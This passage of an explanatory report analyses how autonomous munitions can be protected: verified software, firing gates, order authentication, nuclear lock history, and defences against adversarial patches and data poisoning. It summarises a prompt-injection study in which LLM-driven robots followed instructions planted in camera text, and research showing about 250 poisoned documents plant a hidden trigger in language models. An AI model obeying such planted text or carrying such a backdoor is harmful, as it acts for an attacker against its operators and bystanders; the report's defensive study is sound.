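The earlier defences still matter because of these gaps. A verified kernel does not help if an intruder replaces it before it starts, so the munition also needs secure boot. A malicious chip could defeat both the kernel and secure boot, so the munition's maker still has to check the parts.

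The rest of the aircraft's software was less thoroughly verified than the kernel. Engineers wrote many of the new programs in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors but does not guarantee that a program makes the right decisions. The Little Bird's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Klein and colleagues say that the argument connecting the kernel proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. A proof of correct behaviour rules out only the attacks that the specification covers, and only while the proof's assumptions hold, so DARPA goes too far when it writes that such a proof implies nobody can hack the software.

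### What verification costs, and newer work

Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the budget of the project behind both aircraft at US$18 million over four and a half years. That money paid for new tools as well as the two conversions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of protecting one more type of weapon. Klein and colleagues claim that some highly secure systems now cost less to build this way than with traditional testing, but they helped create the kernel, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

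DARPA is also enthusiastic, but it concedes that some of the methods need experts, ordinary engineers face a steep learning curve, and the tools are less polished and take more effort at the start. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, with some help from the researchers. This suggests that a weapons company could learn the methods, although it might not have the researchers' help.

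PROVERS, a recent DARPA programme, aims to make formal verification tools usable by engineers without expertise in formal methods. Under the programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones in a virtual machine on seL4, a formally verified kernel. The unmodified software completed a simulated surveillance mission with real hardware in the loop, which shows that existing autonomy software can run on a verified kernel. The mission did not test the system against attackers, and keeping all the mission software in one virtual machine leaves its parts exposed to one another.

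Other DARPA tools analyse a weapon's existing code. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience*, they build models of a program's behaviour from its source code, check those models for safety and resilience, and produce evidence for certification. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, for the main trial, partly because it had lower technical and organisational barriers. A successful trial would therefore be weaker evidence that the tools would work on weapons with higher barriers.

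DARPA has also funded work on parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use. The agency says that roughly 80 per cent of the flaws in a widely used public catalogue relate to parsing. A parser is often the first software to handle a radio message from an unknown sender, so verifying it could remove many of the flaws that an attacker with only a transmitter might exploit.

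Adoption of formal methods remains slow. In a July 2026 workshop abstract in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Darren Cofer writes that large technology companies are using these methods successfully at scale, but barriers remain in defence and aerospace companies.

### Protecting the ground station

An intruder in the ground station can set the search area, target type and time limit without breaking anything in the munition. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon*, include zero trust among the protections researchers have proposed for autonomous weapons. A zero-trust system treats every user and device as possibly compromised until it has verified them, even those already inside the network.

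Each member of the munition's crew could log in with a physical token as well as a password. The station could check that a laptop's software is unaltered before connecting it, and each account could allow only the tasks its user's job requires. A maintenance technician, for example, could read fault reports but not change a search area. Someone who stole the technician's password would still face another check before reaching the mission software.

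The weapon can also limit which commands it accepts from each ground station. The Little Bird uses a protocol that allows any compliant ground station to control any compliant drone, with different levels of authority for jobs such as operating the camera or setting a route. Cofer and colleagues used automated proof to check that the aircraft, as designed, would not act on a message from a station without the required level of authority.

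Zero trust does not stop an attacker who has taken over the right person's identity. Cofer and colleagues write that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" in that case. Requiring a second person to approve each mission would help against one stolen identity or one disloyal operator, but not if an intruder controls the software that shows both people what they are approving.

### When the enemy captures one

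Anti-tamper measures are meant to keep an enemy laboratory from extracting anything useful from a captured munition. The maker can encrypt the stored software, disable the ports its engineers used for testing, and keep the keys in a chip that erases them if it detects someone opening the case or applying an unusual voltage.

These measures delay a laboratory more than they stop it. The chip needs power to erase anything, and a crashed munition's battery may be dead. A state that collects several munitions can also ruin the first few while learning how to open the next one. Much therefore depends on whether the munitions share a secret key. A laboratory that extracts a shared key can attack the whole fleet, but if each munition has its own key, what the laboratory learns mostly applies only to the one it captured.

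The software is harder to keep secret than the keys because it is the same in every munition, and DARPA says hostile states have already shown they can steal source code for sensitive military systems. The Red Team's failure on the Little Bird is encouraging because the team had the code from the start and still could not get in. A maker does better to assume the enemy will read the software, and to reserve its most expensive anti-tamper measures for the keys.

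Someone could also tamper with the weapon before launch. Replacing a chip in a depot, for example, would make the kernel proof's assumption about hardware false. If seals and sensors record that a munition's case was opened, the crew can at least avoid launching it.

### The firing gate

HACMS treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft. That rule is sensible for a piloted helicopter but riskier for a munition that carries a warhead and selects its own target. A firing gate sets limits that neither the main computer nor a later order can exceed.

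The gate is a small processor of its own, placed in the firing circuit so that the warhead cannot receive power without its approval. Before launch, the crew loads it with a permitted area, a time window and a target type, and it then accepts no changes. During the flight it approves a detonation only if

$$\text{fire} = R \land A \land T \land K,$$

where *R* means that the main computer has requested it, *A* that the munition is inside the permitted area, *T* that the time window is open and *K* that the target is of the permitted type. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false condition blocks the warhead. Munitions have long had a simpler device on the same principle, which keeps the explosive safe until it senses conditions such as the acceleration of launch.

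The gate can block a bad request from the main computer without determining its cause. If a software fault takes the munition 15 kilometres outside its area and the recognition model mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle, the gate blocks the detonation, just as it would if an intruder had sent the munition there. The gate also works without a radio. If a ceasefire begins while the enemy is jamming the recall signal, the munition can still attack, but only until its time window closes. A shorter window reduces this danger but gives the munition less time to find a target.

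The gate gives much less protection inside the permitted area and time. An intruder who controls the main computer can still choose targets there, so a gate set to a small, empty valley prevents far more harm than one set to a whole province. The gate also cannot stop an intruder from flying the munition into a building and causing damage by impact alone.

The target type is the hardest limit to enforce. If the gate relies on the main computer to report the type, an intruder there can make it report a bus as a radar vehicle. The gate could have its own connection to the receiver that detects radar emissions, and require a radar signal before approving an attack. This would prevent attacks on most buses, but also on every radar that the enemy has switched off. An attacker could still place a transmitter beside something it wanted destroyed.

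False position data can defeat the gate. If the gate and the main computer use the same satellite receiver, a forged signal can lead the munition into the wrong valley while the gate records it as inside its area. The Hornet Mini's separate altimeter likewise failed to protect it from false GPS data.

The gate therefore needs a position estimate that a radio transmitter cannot influence. It can start from a launch point that the crew has checked and follow the munition's movement with its own inertial sensors. Their error grows during the flight, so the gate must leave a margin. Suppose that the permitted area is a square with sides of 20 kilometres and that the gate's estimate may be wrong by up to 3 kilometres (the numbers are invented). If it approves a detonation only when the estimate is at least 3 kilometres inside every edge, the usable part is

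$$\frac{(20-6)^2}{20^2} = \frac{196}{400} = 49\%.$$

Losing half the search area is a serious drawback, and a commander may be tempted to reduce the margin. Better inertial sensors would also reduce it, but their cost may be hard to justify for a munition that flies once.

Time is much easier to protect, because the gate can count down from launch with its own clock. Even an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a fraction of a second over two hours. If the gate took the time from satellite signals instead, an attacker who forged them could keep its window open too long.

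The gate also gives an attacker a new way to disable the munition. If it blocks the warhead whenever satellite and inertial positions disagree, the enemy can forge a satellite signal to cause a disagreement. This is better for people on the ground than an attack in the wrong place, but the owner loses the weapon. A design flaw in the gate could also disable a whole fleet. The gate's small size helps prevent this, because a few thousand lines of code are far easier to verify formally than everything in the main computer.

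### Hijacked missions that break no safety rule

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested a related design for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists a DARPA programme, SAFRON, that seeks ways to ensure robots controlled by large AI models do what soldiers direct.

Chepuri and Srivastava point out that ordinary safety checks look for physical dangers, such as collisions and excessive speed, but not for unauthorised changes of plan. In their example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice saying that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot's language model changes the destination, and a safety check approves the new route because it is physically safe, even though nobody authorised the robot to go there.

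AuthGuard-R puts two gates between the language model and the robot's controls:

- The authorisation gate compares each action with a mission that the operator has signed, which names the robot and the permitted actions, objects, places and times.
- The safety gate separately checks whether the action is physically safe.

The robot acts only if both gates approve. The system also records where each piece of information came from, so that only a newly signed mission, and not text the camera has read, can change the destination.

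In the first test, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorised actions that broke no safety rule. The safety gate alone let all 11 through. The safety and authorisation gates together blocked them all and allowed all seven legitimate actions. The researchers then ran 120 trials on each of two language models, with instructions planted in sources such as camera text and audio transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 23 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

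The researchers counted a trial as a deviation when the model changed a protected part of the mission, and the gate checks those same parts, so its perfect score mainly shows that its code works. The more useful result is how often the models obeyed a planted instruction, because it shows that a designer cannot rely on the model to protect the mission. The researchers call the results preliminary and have not yet tried the system in a full simulator or on a moving robot.

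They also prove mathematically that the authorisation gate accepts only actions that the signed mission permits. The proof does not cover attackers who steal the operator's signing key, take over the gate or its clock, or insert commands after the gate. A disloyal operator can also sign a harmful mission, and someone can flood the gate with messages or cut its power. The proof also assumes that the robot's location is correct. If the robot is in Room 103 but its software places it in Room 101, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room. A munition's firing gate may likewise approve an attack in the wrong valley.

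The gate also lets through errors in the mission. In an early trial, the researchers meant the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission. The gate allowed the robot's plan to return because nothing in the signed mission prohibited it. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A munition's crew would have to find such an omission before launch.

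## How does a weapon tell a genuine order from a forged one?

A weapon can check whether an order came from someone who holds the right secret key. Guessing the key to a modern check is so hard that an attacker will usually try to steal it or recruit someone allowed to use it. Nuclear forces have worked on this problem since the early 1960s. Some of their methods would suit cheap conventional weapons, but a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also prevent the owner from using the weapon.

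### Checking an order

Suppose the crew of the radar-hunting munition wants to recall it. In the simplest scheme, the ground station and the munition share a secret key, a long random number that the crew loaded before launch.

1. The ground station writes the order and adds a counter, a number that goes up with every message.
2. It runs the order, the counter and the key through a fixed mathematical function. The result is a short string of bits called an authentication tag.
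3. It transmits the order, the counter and the tag, but never the key.
4. The munition runs the order and counter through the same function with its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag, it discards the order.
5. If they match, the munition checks that the counter is higher than the one on the last order it accepted.

If an enemy changes any part of the order, the tag will almost certainly no longer match. The counter lets the munition reject a genuine order that the enemy has recorded and sent again, which is called a replay attack. A timestamp does this too, and also lets the munition reject an order that the enemy has blocked and held back for an hour, but the munition then needs a trustworthy clock.

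With a shared key, anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so capturing one munition can endanger every other that uses the same key. Digital signatures, which secure boot also uses, avoid this because the crew keeps the private key and the munition holds only the public one. A signature can also help investigators show afterwards whose key approved an attack. A shared-key tag gives a third party no such proof, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) point out in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft American standard.

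Signatures are longer than tags, which matters when jamming leaves room for only a few bits. A common type takes 512 bits, about ten times as many as a short tag. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives an extreme case of one bit a minute for messages to submerged submarines. At that speed, a 48-bit tag takes 48 minutes and a 512-bit signature takes about eight and a half hours.

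### Authentication on ordinary drones

Armed forces publish little about their protocols, but MAVLink, a common drone protocol, is public. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes signing messages with a 48-bit tag made from a shared key. A drone that follows the rules discards any signed message whose timestamp is older than that of the previous one on the same channel, or more than a minute behind the drone's clock.

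Many drones never run this check. PX4, a free autopilot program that uses the protocol, leaves signing off by default and accepts every message until the owner loads a key and changes a setting, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. In March 2026 the CVE Program, a public catalogue of software flaws, listed this as *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

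Even with signing on, PX4 keeps the key on a removable memory card. Anyone holding the drone can read the key, or remove the card to switch off the check. The software accepts new keys only through a USB cable, so an attacker with just a radio can't replace the key. But most owners turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, which typically returns the stored timestamp to an old value and weakens the protection against replay. A military munition may have none of these faults, but they show how sound cryptography can fail because of a default setting or a habit.

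### Guessing a tag and stealing a key

An attacker without the key can attach a random tag to a forged order and hope that it matches. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the attacker tries 1,000 a second without repeating any, the right one turns up, on average, halfway through:

$$\frac{2^{32}}{2 \times 1000} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 25\ \text{days}.$$

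A 48-bit tag takes about 4,500 years on average, and a 64-bit tag about 290 million years.

An attacker who needs 25 days on average to forge an order could still succeed during a munition's two-hour flight. The attacker can make 7.2 million attempts in that time, which gives a chance of about one in 600. Against 600 munitions with different keys, the attacker could expect to fool about one. A 48-bit tag cuts the chance for each munition to about one in 39 million.

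Sönmez Turan and Brandão's draft also calls for a limit on failed checks for each key. That is sensible for an office network, but an enemy could send a munition invalid messages until it reached the limit and stopped accepting orders, including a recall. A longer tag is better protection for a munition.

Someone who steals the key can forge an order on the first attempt, so most of the work lies in managing keys, which means creating, distributing, storing and replacing them. The crew can give each munition its own key, load it by cable and delete it when the mission ends, so that a key from a wreck is useless by the time a laboratory extracts it. Replacing a stolen key is harder once a munition is in flight, because the crew can reach it only over a channel on which the thief can now impersonate them.

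With public-key signatures, the munition holds only a public key, which an attacker cannot use to forge orders. The private key stays on the crew's side, and an attacker who steals it may be able to command the whole fleet. The owner can keep that key inside a device that signs orders without revealing it. This stops a thief from copying the key, but an insider who is allowed to use the device can still sign any order.

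Authentication also cannot show that an order rests on true information, since an order based on false data can still carry genuine signatures. Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis warn in a World Economic Forum article on nuclear weapons that leaders who rely on false data could launch by mistake.

### Should an attack order need more proof than an abort?

A munition can make two mistakes with any order, and their costs depend on what the order says.

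| Order | The munition accepts a forgery | The munition rejects a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | It may kill people its owner never meant to harm | The target escapes |
| Abort | The owner wastes a weapon | It may carry out an attack its commander has called off |

Requiring more proof makes the munition less likely to accept a forged order but more likely to reject a genuine one. Accepting a forgery is usually the worse mistake for an attack order, so the munition should require strong proof before acting on one. An abort should require little proof, because rejecting a genuine abort is usually worse than accepting a forged one. Orders that widen the search area or extend the time window are closer to an attack order than to an abort, so they should also require strong proof. The firing gate is stricter still and accepts no changes after launch.

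The main objection to an easy abort is that the enemy could use it too. If 200 munitions share one abort code, an enemy who learns it can bring down all of them with one transmission, perhaps at the start of an offensive. A forged abort can also get people killed. If sent to a Phalanx gun, it would let incoming missiles hit the ship, so for a defensive weapon the harms in the table may be reversed. An owner who loses a fleet this way once may also remove the abort altogether, which leaves civilians worse off than a stricter abort would have.

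Part of this problem is avoidable, because an order can be verified by cryptography or by human approval. Checking a long authentication tag takes a fraction of a second, so an abort order can carry one as strong as an attack order's. A second person's approval can take minutes, so the owner should not require it for aborts. Each munition can also have its own abort code and store only a cryptographic hash of it, from which nobody can work out the code. An enemy who takes one munition apart then learns nothing that would stop the others.

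The ground station still holds all 200 codes, and an intruder there could send them. The owner could require a second approval for any abort that covers more than, say, ten munitions. But in a ceasefire a commander needs to recall everything at once, and it would be seriously dangerous if the second approver couldn't be found. It seems better to accept some risk of losing the fleet when the munitions hunt over land where civilians live, but probably not when they are a ship's last defence against missiles.

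### How nuclear forces handle the problem

Nuclear planners face the same conflict with much higher stakes. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, described it to the US Senate as the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available if the president orders their use, but they must never be used by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one goal can undermine the other. Feaver warns against designs that make a force "fail impotent", because an enemy who expects such a failure may be tempted to strike first.

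The US Air Force designed the launch procedure for Minuteman missiles, the country's land-based nuclear force, so that a single crew can neither start a launch nor stop one. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, both members of a crew must turn their keys together, and a launch requires votes from two crews. If one launch centre tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it.

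A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs from public sources, writes that the original worry was about American weapons stationed with allies. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. Many officers resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted, and feared the locks would make weapons less reliable. The generals accepted the locks because the Soviets could not use any locked weapons they captured, so the weapons could be stationed nearer the front.

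Recent permissive action links (PALs) take codes of 6 or 12 digits, and entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon. Bellovin infers that the lock doesn't contain the vital secret, so an enemy can't learn how to arm the weapon by taking it apart. He also thinks the lock must interrupt something every weapon of its kind needs in order to explode. Installation was slow. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

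Two-person control requires two qualified people to act together, so that one disloyal or unstable person cannot use a weapon. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says that one person could not turn both Minuteman keys because the switches were 12 feet apart. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reports having read that every launch officer worked out how to turn both alone with a spoon and string. That officer would still have needed a second crew's vote to launch. Crews have also broken related rules. In 2013, the Air Force punished crews at two bases for leaving the blast door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*.

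**Environmental sensors** keep a warhead inert until it has experienced the conditions of a real flight. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, lists these for a missile: strong acceleration, free fall, then deceleration and heat. Dropping a warhead from a lorry would not produce this sequence. The sensors protect much better against accidents than against sabotage, since someone could presumably fake their signals, which Bellovin believes come from outside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier. A related safety device blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular 24-bit signal. The pattern is unclassified because it only needs to be one that no accident would produce.

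### Did Minuteman crews use a code of eight zeros?

Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in 2004 that the code for unlocking the missiles had been 00000000 until 1977. He said the Air Force worried more about launch delays than about unauthorised launches. The military told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported.

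Blair (2015) replied with page references. He quotes a 1973 technical manual, according to which the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and says the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 checklist includes such a step. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to that history, in 1977 the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that one officer could safely sleep on duty, and to send the code with the launch order instead.

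This evidence strongly favours Blair. The Air Force may have meant that switches left at zero did not count as a code, but that distinction matters fairly little because, according to the official history, crews before 1977 had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the digits were. Bellovin corrects Blair's description of the switches as a PAL, which is part of the warhead; they belonged to a system that controlled the missile. He also differs from Blair on how the episode ended, saying that real codes were introduced after Blair took the matter to Congress.

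Modern drones that run PX4 allow the same shortcut. PX4 treats a key of all zeros with a zero timestamp as no key, and accepts every message.

### What carries over to conventional weapons

The PAL's protection against capture is the feature best suited to autonomous weapons. Its designers had to assume that an enemy would get hold of the weapon, and armies lose far more drones and munitions than nuclear warheads. A munition that holds only public keys and fingerprints likewise keeps the vital secret elsewhere. Permanent lockout after wrong codes is less suitable. It works for a lock that someone must stand beside, but on munitions that take codes by radio, it would let the enemy disable them from a distance by sending wrong codes.

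The large number and low cost of these weapons are a bigger obstacle. The electronics for checking a signature are cheap, but nuclear security also depends on people. Wiese describes monthly training that includes three days on codes, and a programme that screens everyone with access to the weapons for reliability. An army could hardly train and screen every soldier who launches a munition this way, but it could do so for the few people who hold the private keys, which is another reason to prefer public-key cryptography.

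Short decision times rule out two-person control over each attack. Two people cannot confer about every missile that a Phalanx shoots at, and nobody approves the lorry that the radar-hunting munition selects. Two people can still approve the munition's mission before launch, but neither would see what it hits.

Environmental sensors help a loitering munition mostly at the start of its flight, when they can confirm that someone launched it. They can confirm little else, because the munition may turn anywhere within its area for two hours. A ballistic warhead follows a predictable path, so its sensors can check for deviations. The nearest equivalent for a loitering munition is the firing gate's limits on area and time.

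How much misuse an owner will tolerate also depends on the weapon. One unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a nuclear war, so governments accept expensive and awkward precautions. A commander who loses a battle because munitions stayed locked will be less willing to accept them. One result is what Feaver calls the "paradox of control", in which the more tightly superiors restrict a unit, the more reason it has to find workarounds they don't know about.

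### When the lock keeps out its owner

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches can make authorised ones harder. In the simplest case, the authorisation code does not arrive.

Suppose the radar-hunting munition will not launch without an unlock code, and headquarters sends a new one each day. If each delivery fails with probability *q* and a code stays valid for *n* days, the crew has no working code only when the last *n* deliveries have all failed:

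$$P(\text{locked out}) = q^n.$$

With *q* at one in five (an invented number), a one-day code leaves the crew locked out 20 per cent of the time, and a three-day code only 0.8 per cent. But an enemy who captures the munitions along with the three-day code may be able to use them for up to three days. The formula also holds only if failures are independent. An enemy who jams the radio for a week causes seven failures in a row, most likely in the week of an attack, when the crew needs the munitions most.

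The United States spent heavily to get nuclear orders through. From 1963, it kept rockets ready to fly over the missile fields during a nuclear attack and broadcast launch orders, including the code, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. It retired the rockets after the Cold War, but aircraft can still launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the crews underground cannot. No army will build backups like these for munitions it uses by the hundred.

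A cheaper solution is to hand out codes before the fighting starts. This keeps the munitions usable when communications fail, but it also lets every unit fire without further permission. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make the crisis more dangerous. The stakes are lower with conventional munitions, but a nervous unit on a tense border could still start a fight its government was trying to avoid. Codes that work only in a particular area and for a few days would reduce this risk, provided headquarters can predict where and when the unit will need to fire.

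## Can the target-recognition model be protected from deception and tampering?

The model can be only partly protected. An enemy can fool it without access to the weapon by changing what the weapon's camera films. The defences that researchers have measured reduce this problem but don't remove it. Tampering with the model before launch is harder, because the owner can control most of the training data. But if someone does plant a hidden trigger in the model, the owner is unlikely to find it.

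### Why deception needs no break-in

The radar-hunting munition's camera records whatever is in front of it. Isolation (removing or restricting a weapon's connections) doesn't help, since a munition with no radio would still film a fake radar vehicle. Authentication doesn't help either, because the light from a lorry carries no digital signature. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and other AI-controlled machines, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that the environment itself becomes the attack surface, and that such attacks can keep working across different models and after software updates.

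The oldest method is the decoy, such as an inflatable radar vehicle, which can fool a person as well as a model. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer, often with a pattern that would not fool a person. Software repeatedly adjusts the pattern, keeping the changes that move the model's score in the direction the attacker wants. This is easiest with a copy of the model, which a captured munition might provide. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on camouflage that hides soldiers from drones, reports that people easily notice many of these patterns. A pilot watching the video could therefore spot them, but nobody watches the video from the munition.

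An enemy can use either method to hide a radar vehicle or to make something else look like one. Hiding the vehicle wastes the munition, while a false radar vehicle can get people killed. Most published experiments test hiding, so there is less evidence about the more dangerous kind of deception.

An attacker can tamper with the model earlier, through data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. The behaviour often depends on a hidden trigger, and the model works normally until the trigger appears. For example, a poisoned model might give a high score to any vehicle with a certain symbol painted on its roof. Secure boot would not stop this if the maker had signed the poisoned model.

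### From the laboratory to the field

In the most informative recent field test, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (*FlyTrap*, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone stays at a fixed distance by keeping the person the same size in its camera image. The pattern made the tracking software mark an area smaller than the person, so the drone moved closer to compensate.

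The team first tried this on four tracking models whose inner workings it knew. The umbrella brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial. But an experimenter carried the drone by hand, and the team had designed the patterns from videos of the same person in the same place.

The team then flew three commercial drones whose software it did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres in six flights and never crashed. Of the two lighter drones, the DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones, and it happened to resemble a standing person. Ten flights per drone is a small sample, and following a person is a different task from recognising a radar vehicle. Still, the drop in success suggests that an attacker gains a lot from having the exact model, which gives the munition's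 owner a reason to keep the model secret.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) studied patterns that hide cars from an overhead camera. In simulation, patterned strips on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by about 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a patterned sheet on the roof. On a real side street, filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof sheet worked better. It cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the ground strips cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car.

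These street figures are probably older than the paper, and it is safest to treat them as 2021 data. Woo and Lee's table of field results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and the numbers of video frames match that trial exactly.

In simulation, Woo and Lee also compared the optimised roof sheet with a random pattern of the same size. The optimised sheet lowered the model's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it finds and labels objects, from 56 to 6. The random pattern lowered it to 20, so most of the drop in this score came from covering the roof rather than from optimising the pattern.

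Other "real-world" tests are less like battlefield conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns on 1:24 scale model cars. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector gave the pedestrian a score above 0.9 when they held blank paper but missed them when they held the pattern. The paper warns that it was hard to keep the weather, lighting and positions the same.

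Results from earlier overhead tests differ on how serious the threat is. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) describes one test that found the attack worked outdoors, and another that found it was much harder than earlier work had assumed and that the real threat may be lower.

Ordinary camouflage may be the bigger problem. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8 on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or specialised military camouflage. None of that camouflage had been designed using a copy of the detector. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, the vehicles were still clearly visible, and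 the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. From a munition a few hundred metres up, the view would be different and the targets would appear much smaller.

### Training on disguises

Adversarial training means adding deceptive examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to identify them correctly. Stein and colleagues used a similar method for camouflage. They used image-editing models to add camouflage to their training photographs, then trained detectors on three real images for every edited one.

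The best general-purpose mixture raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without noticeably lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. That recovers less than half of the drop caused by camouflage. Drawing plain black bars across the training images raised the score to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

The gain was also uneven. The edited images helped greatly with foliage and netting, but the score on specialised military camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9 because the editing model had not learned what it looked like. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of examples and doubled the share of edited images, that score rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9. Training protects best against the disguises its designers thought of, and an enemy can choose another after seeing how the munition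 behaves. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method for tracking software like that on the umbrella-chasing drones.

### Checking one reading against another

Software can also check for signs of deception, such as an object that changes shape implausibly from one frame to the next. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks. One, PercepGuard, raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases when tested against the basic umbrella pattern. When the team redesigned the pattern to produce plausible movement, the rate fell to 2.8 per cent.

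A second check, VOGUES, caught the redesigned pattern 52.4 per cent of the time, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3 per cent of ordinary umbrellas. Its owner would have to put up with frequent false alarms or switch it off.

Requiring two different sensors to agree is more promising, because one trick may not fool both. Suppose the munition has an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, each of which recognises 90 per cent of real radar vehicles and mistakes one bus in 50 for a radar vehicle. These numbers are invented, and the calculations below assume that the cameras' errors are independent. If both cameras must agree, bystanders are safer because the munition mistakes only one bus in 2,500, but it recognises only 81 per cent of the radars. If either camera is enough, it recognises 99 per cent of the radars but puts bystanders at more risk, because it mistakes about one bus in 25.

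Two sensors' errors are unlikely to be independent when an enemy causes them. Someone who builds a decoy can put a heater in it to fool a thermal sensor too. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues on physical attacks that defeat a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner together. A second sensor therefore makes deception harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends on how different the two sensors are.

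### How many poisoned examples does a trigger need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents to tamper with a large model, not a percentage of the training data as researchers used to assume. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

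Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but inserting 100 did not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share during fine-tuning, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

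The figure of 250 may not carry over to target recognition. The trigger in the experiment was an exact string of characters, whereas a symbol on a roof looks different from every height and angle and in every light. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more examples, or whether the trigger survives the safety training that language models normally receive afterwards. A weapon's maker can also choose its own training photographs, whereas language models are trained on public web pages that almost anyone can edit.

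Poisoned images are also easier to notice in a small dataset. Stein and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 360 photographs, so 250 poisoned ones would have made up most of the set, and one person could have checked them all in an afternoon. But the detector's makers had already trained it on several large general-purpose image collections, where 250 poisoned images would be much harder to notice. A munition's model will probably also start with training on such collections, because few armies have enough photographs of enemy radars to train one from scratch.

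### Keeping the data clean and looking for triggers

Data provenance is a record of where each training image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. The record makes it harder for an outsider to slip images in, and helps investigators trace them afterwards. It is weaker against an employee who labels images, because the images that employee poisons will have valid records. Inspecting the data also has limits. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data.

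The record also has to cover the tools. One of the editing models Stein and colleagues used to make their synthetic camouflage was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nothing suggests anyone tampered with it, but a NATO army that trained its munitions this way would be relying on a possible adversary's software to defend against deception.

If a trigger does get in, ordinary testing will probably miss it. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares has 2<sup>100</sup> possible patterns, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing a close match may not expose the trigger either. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues showed poisoned models a phrase that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally.

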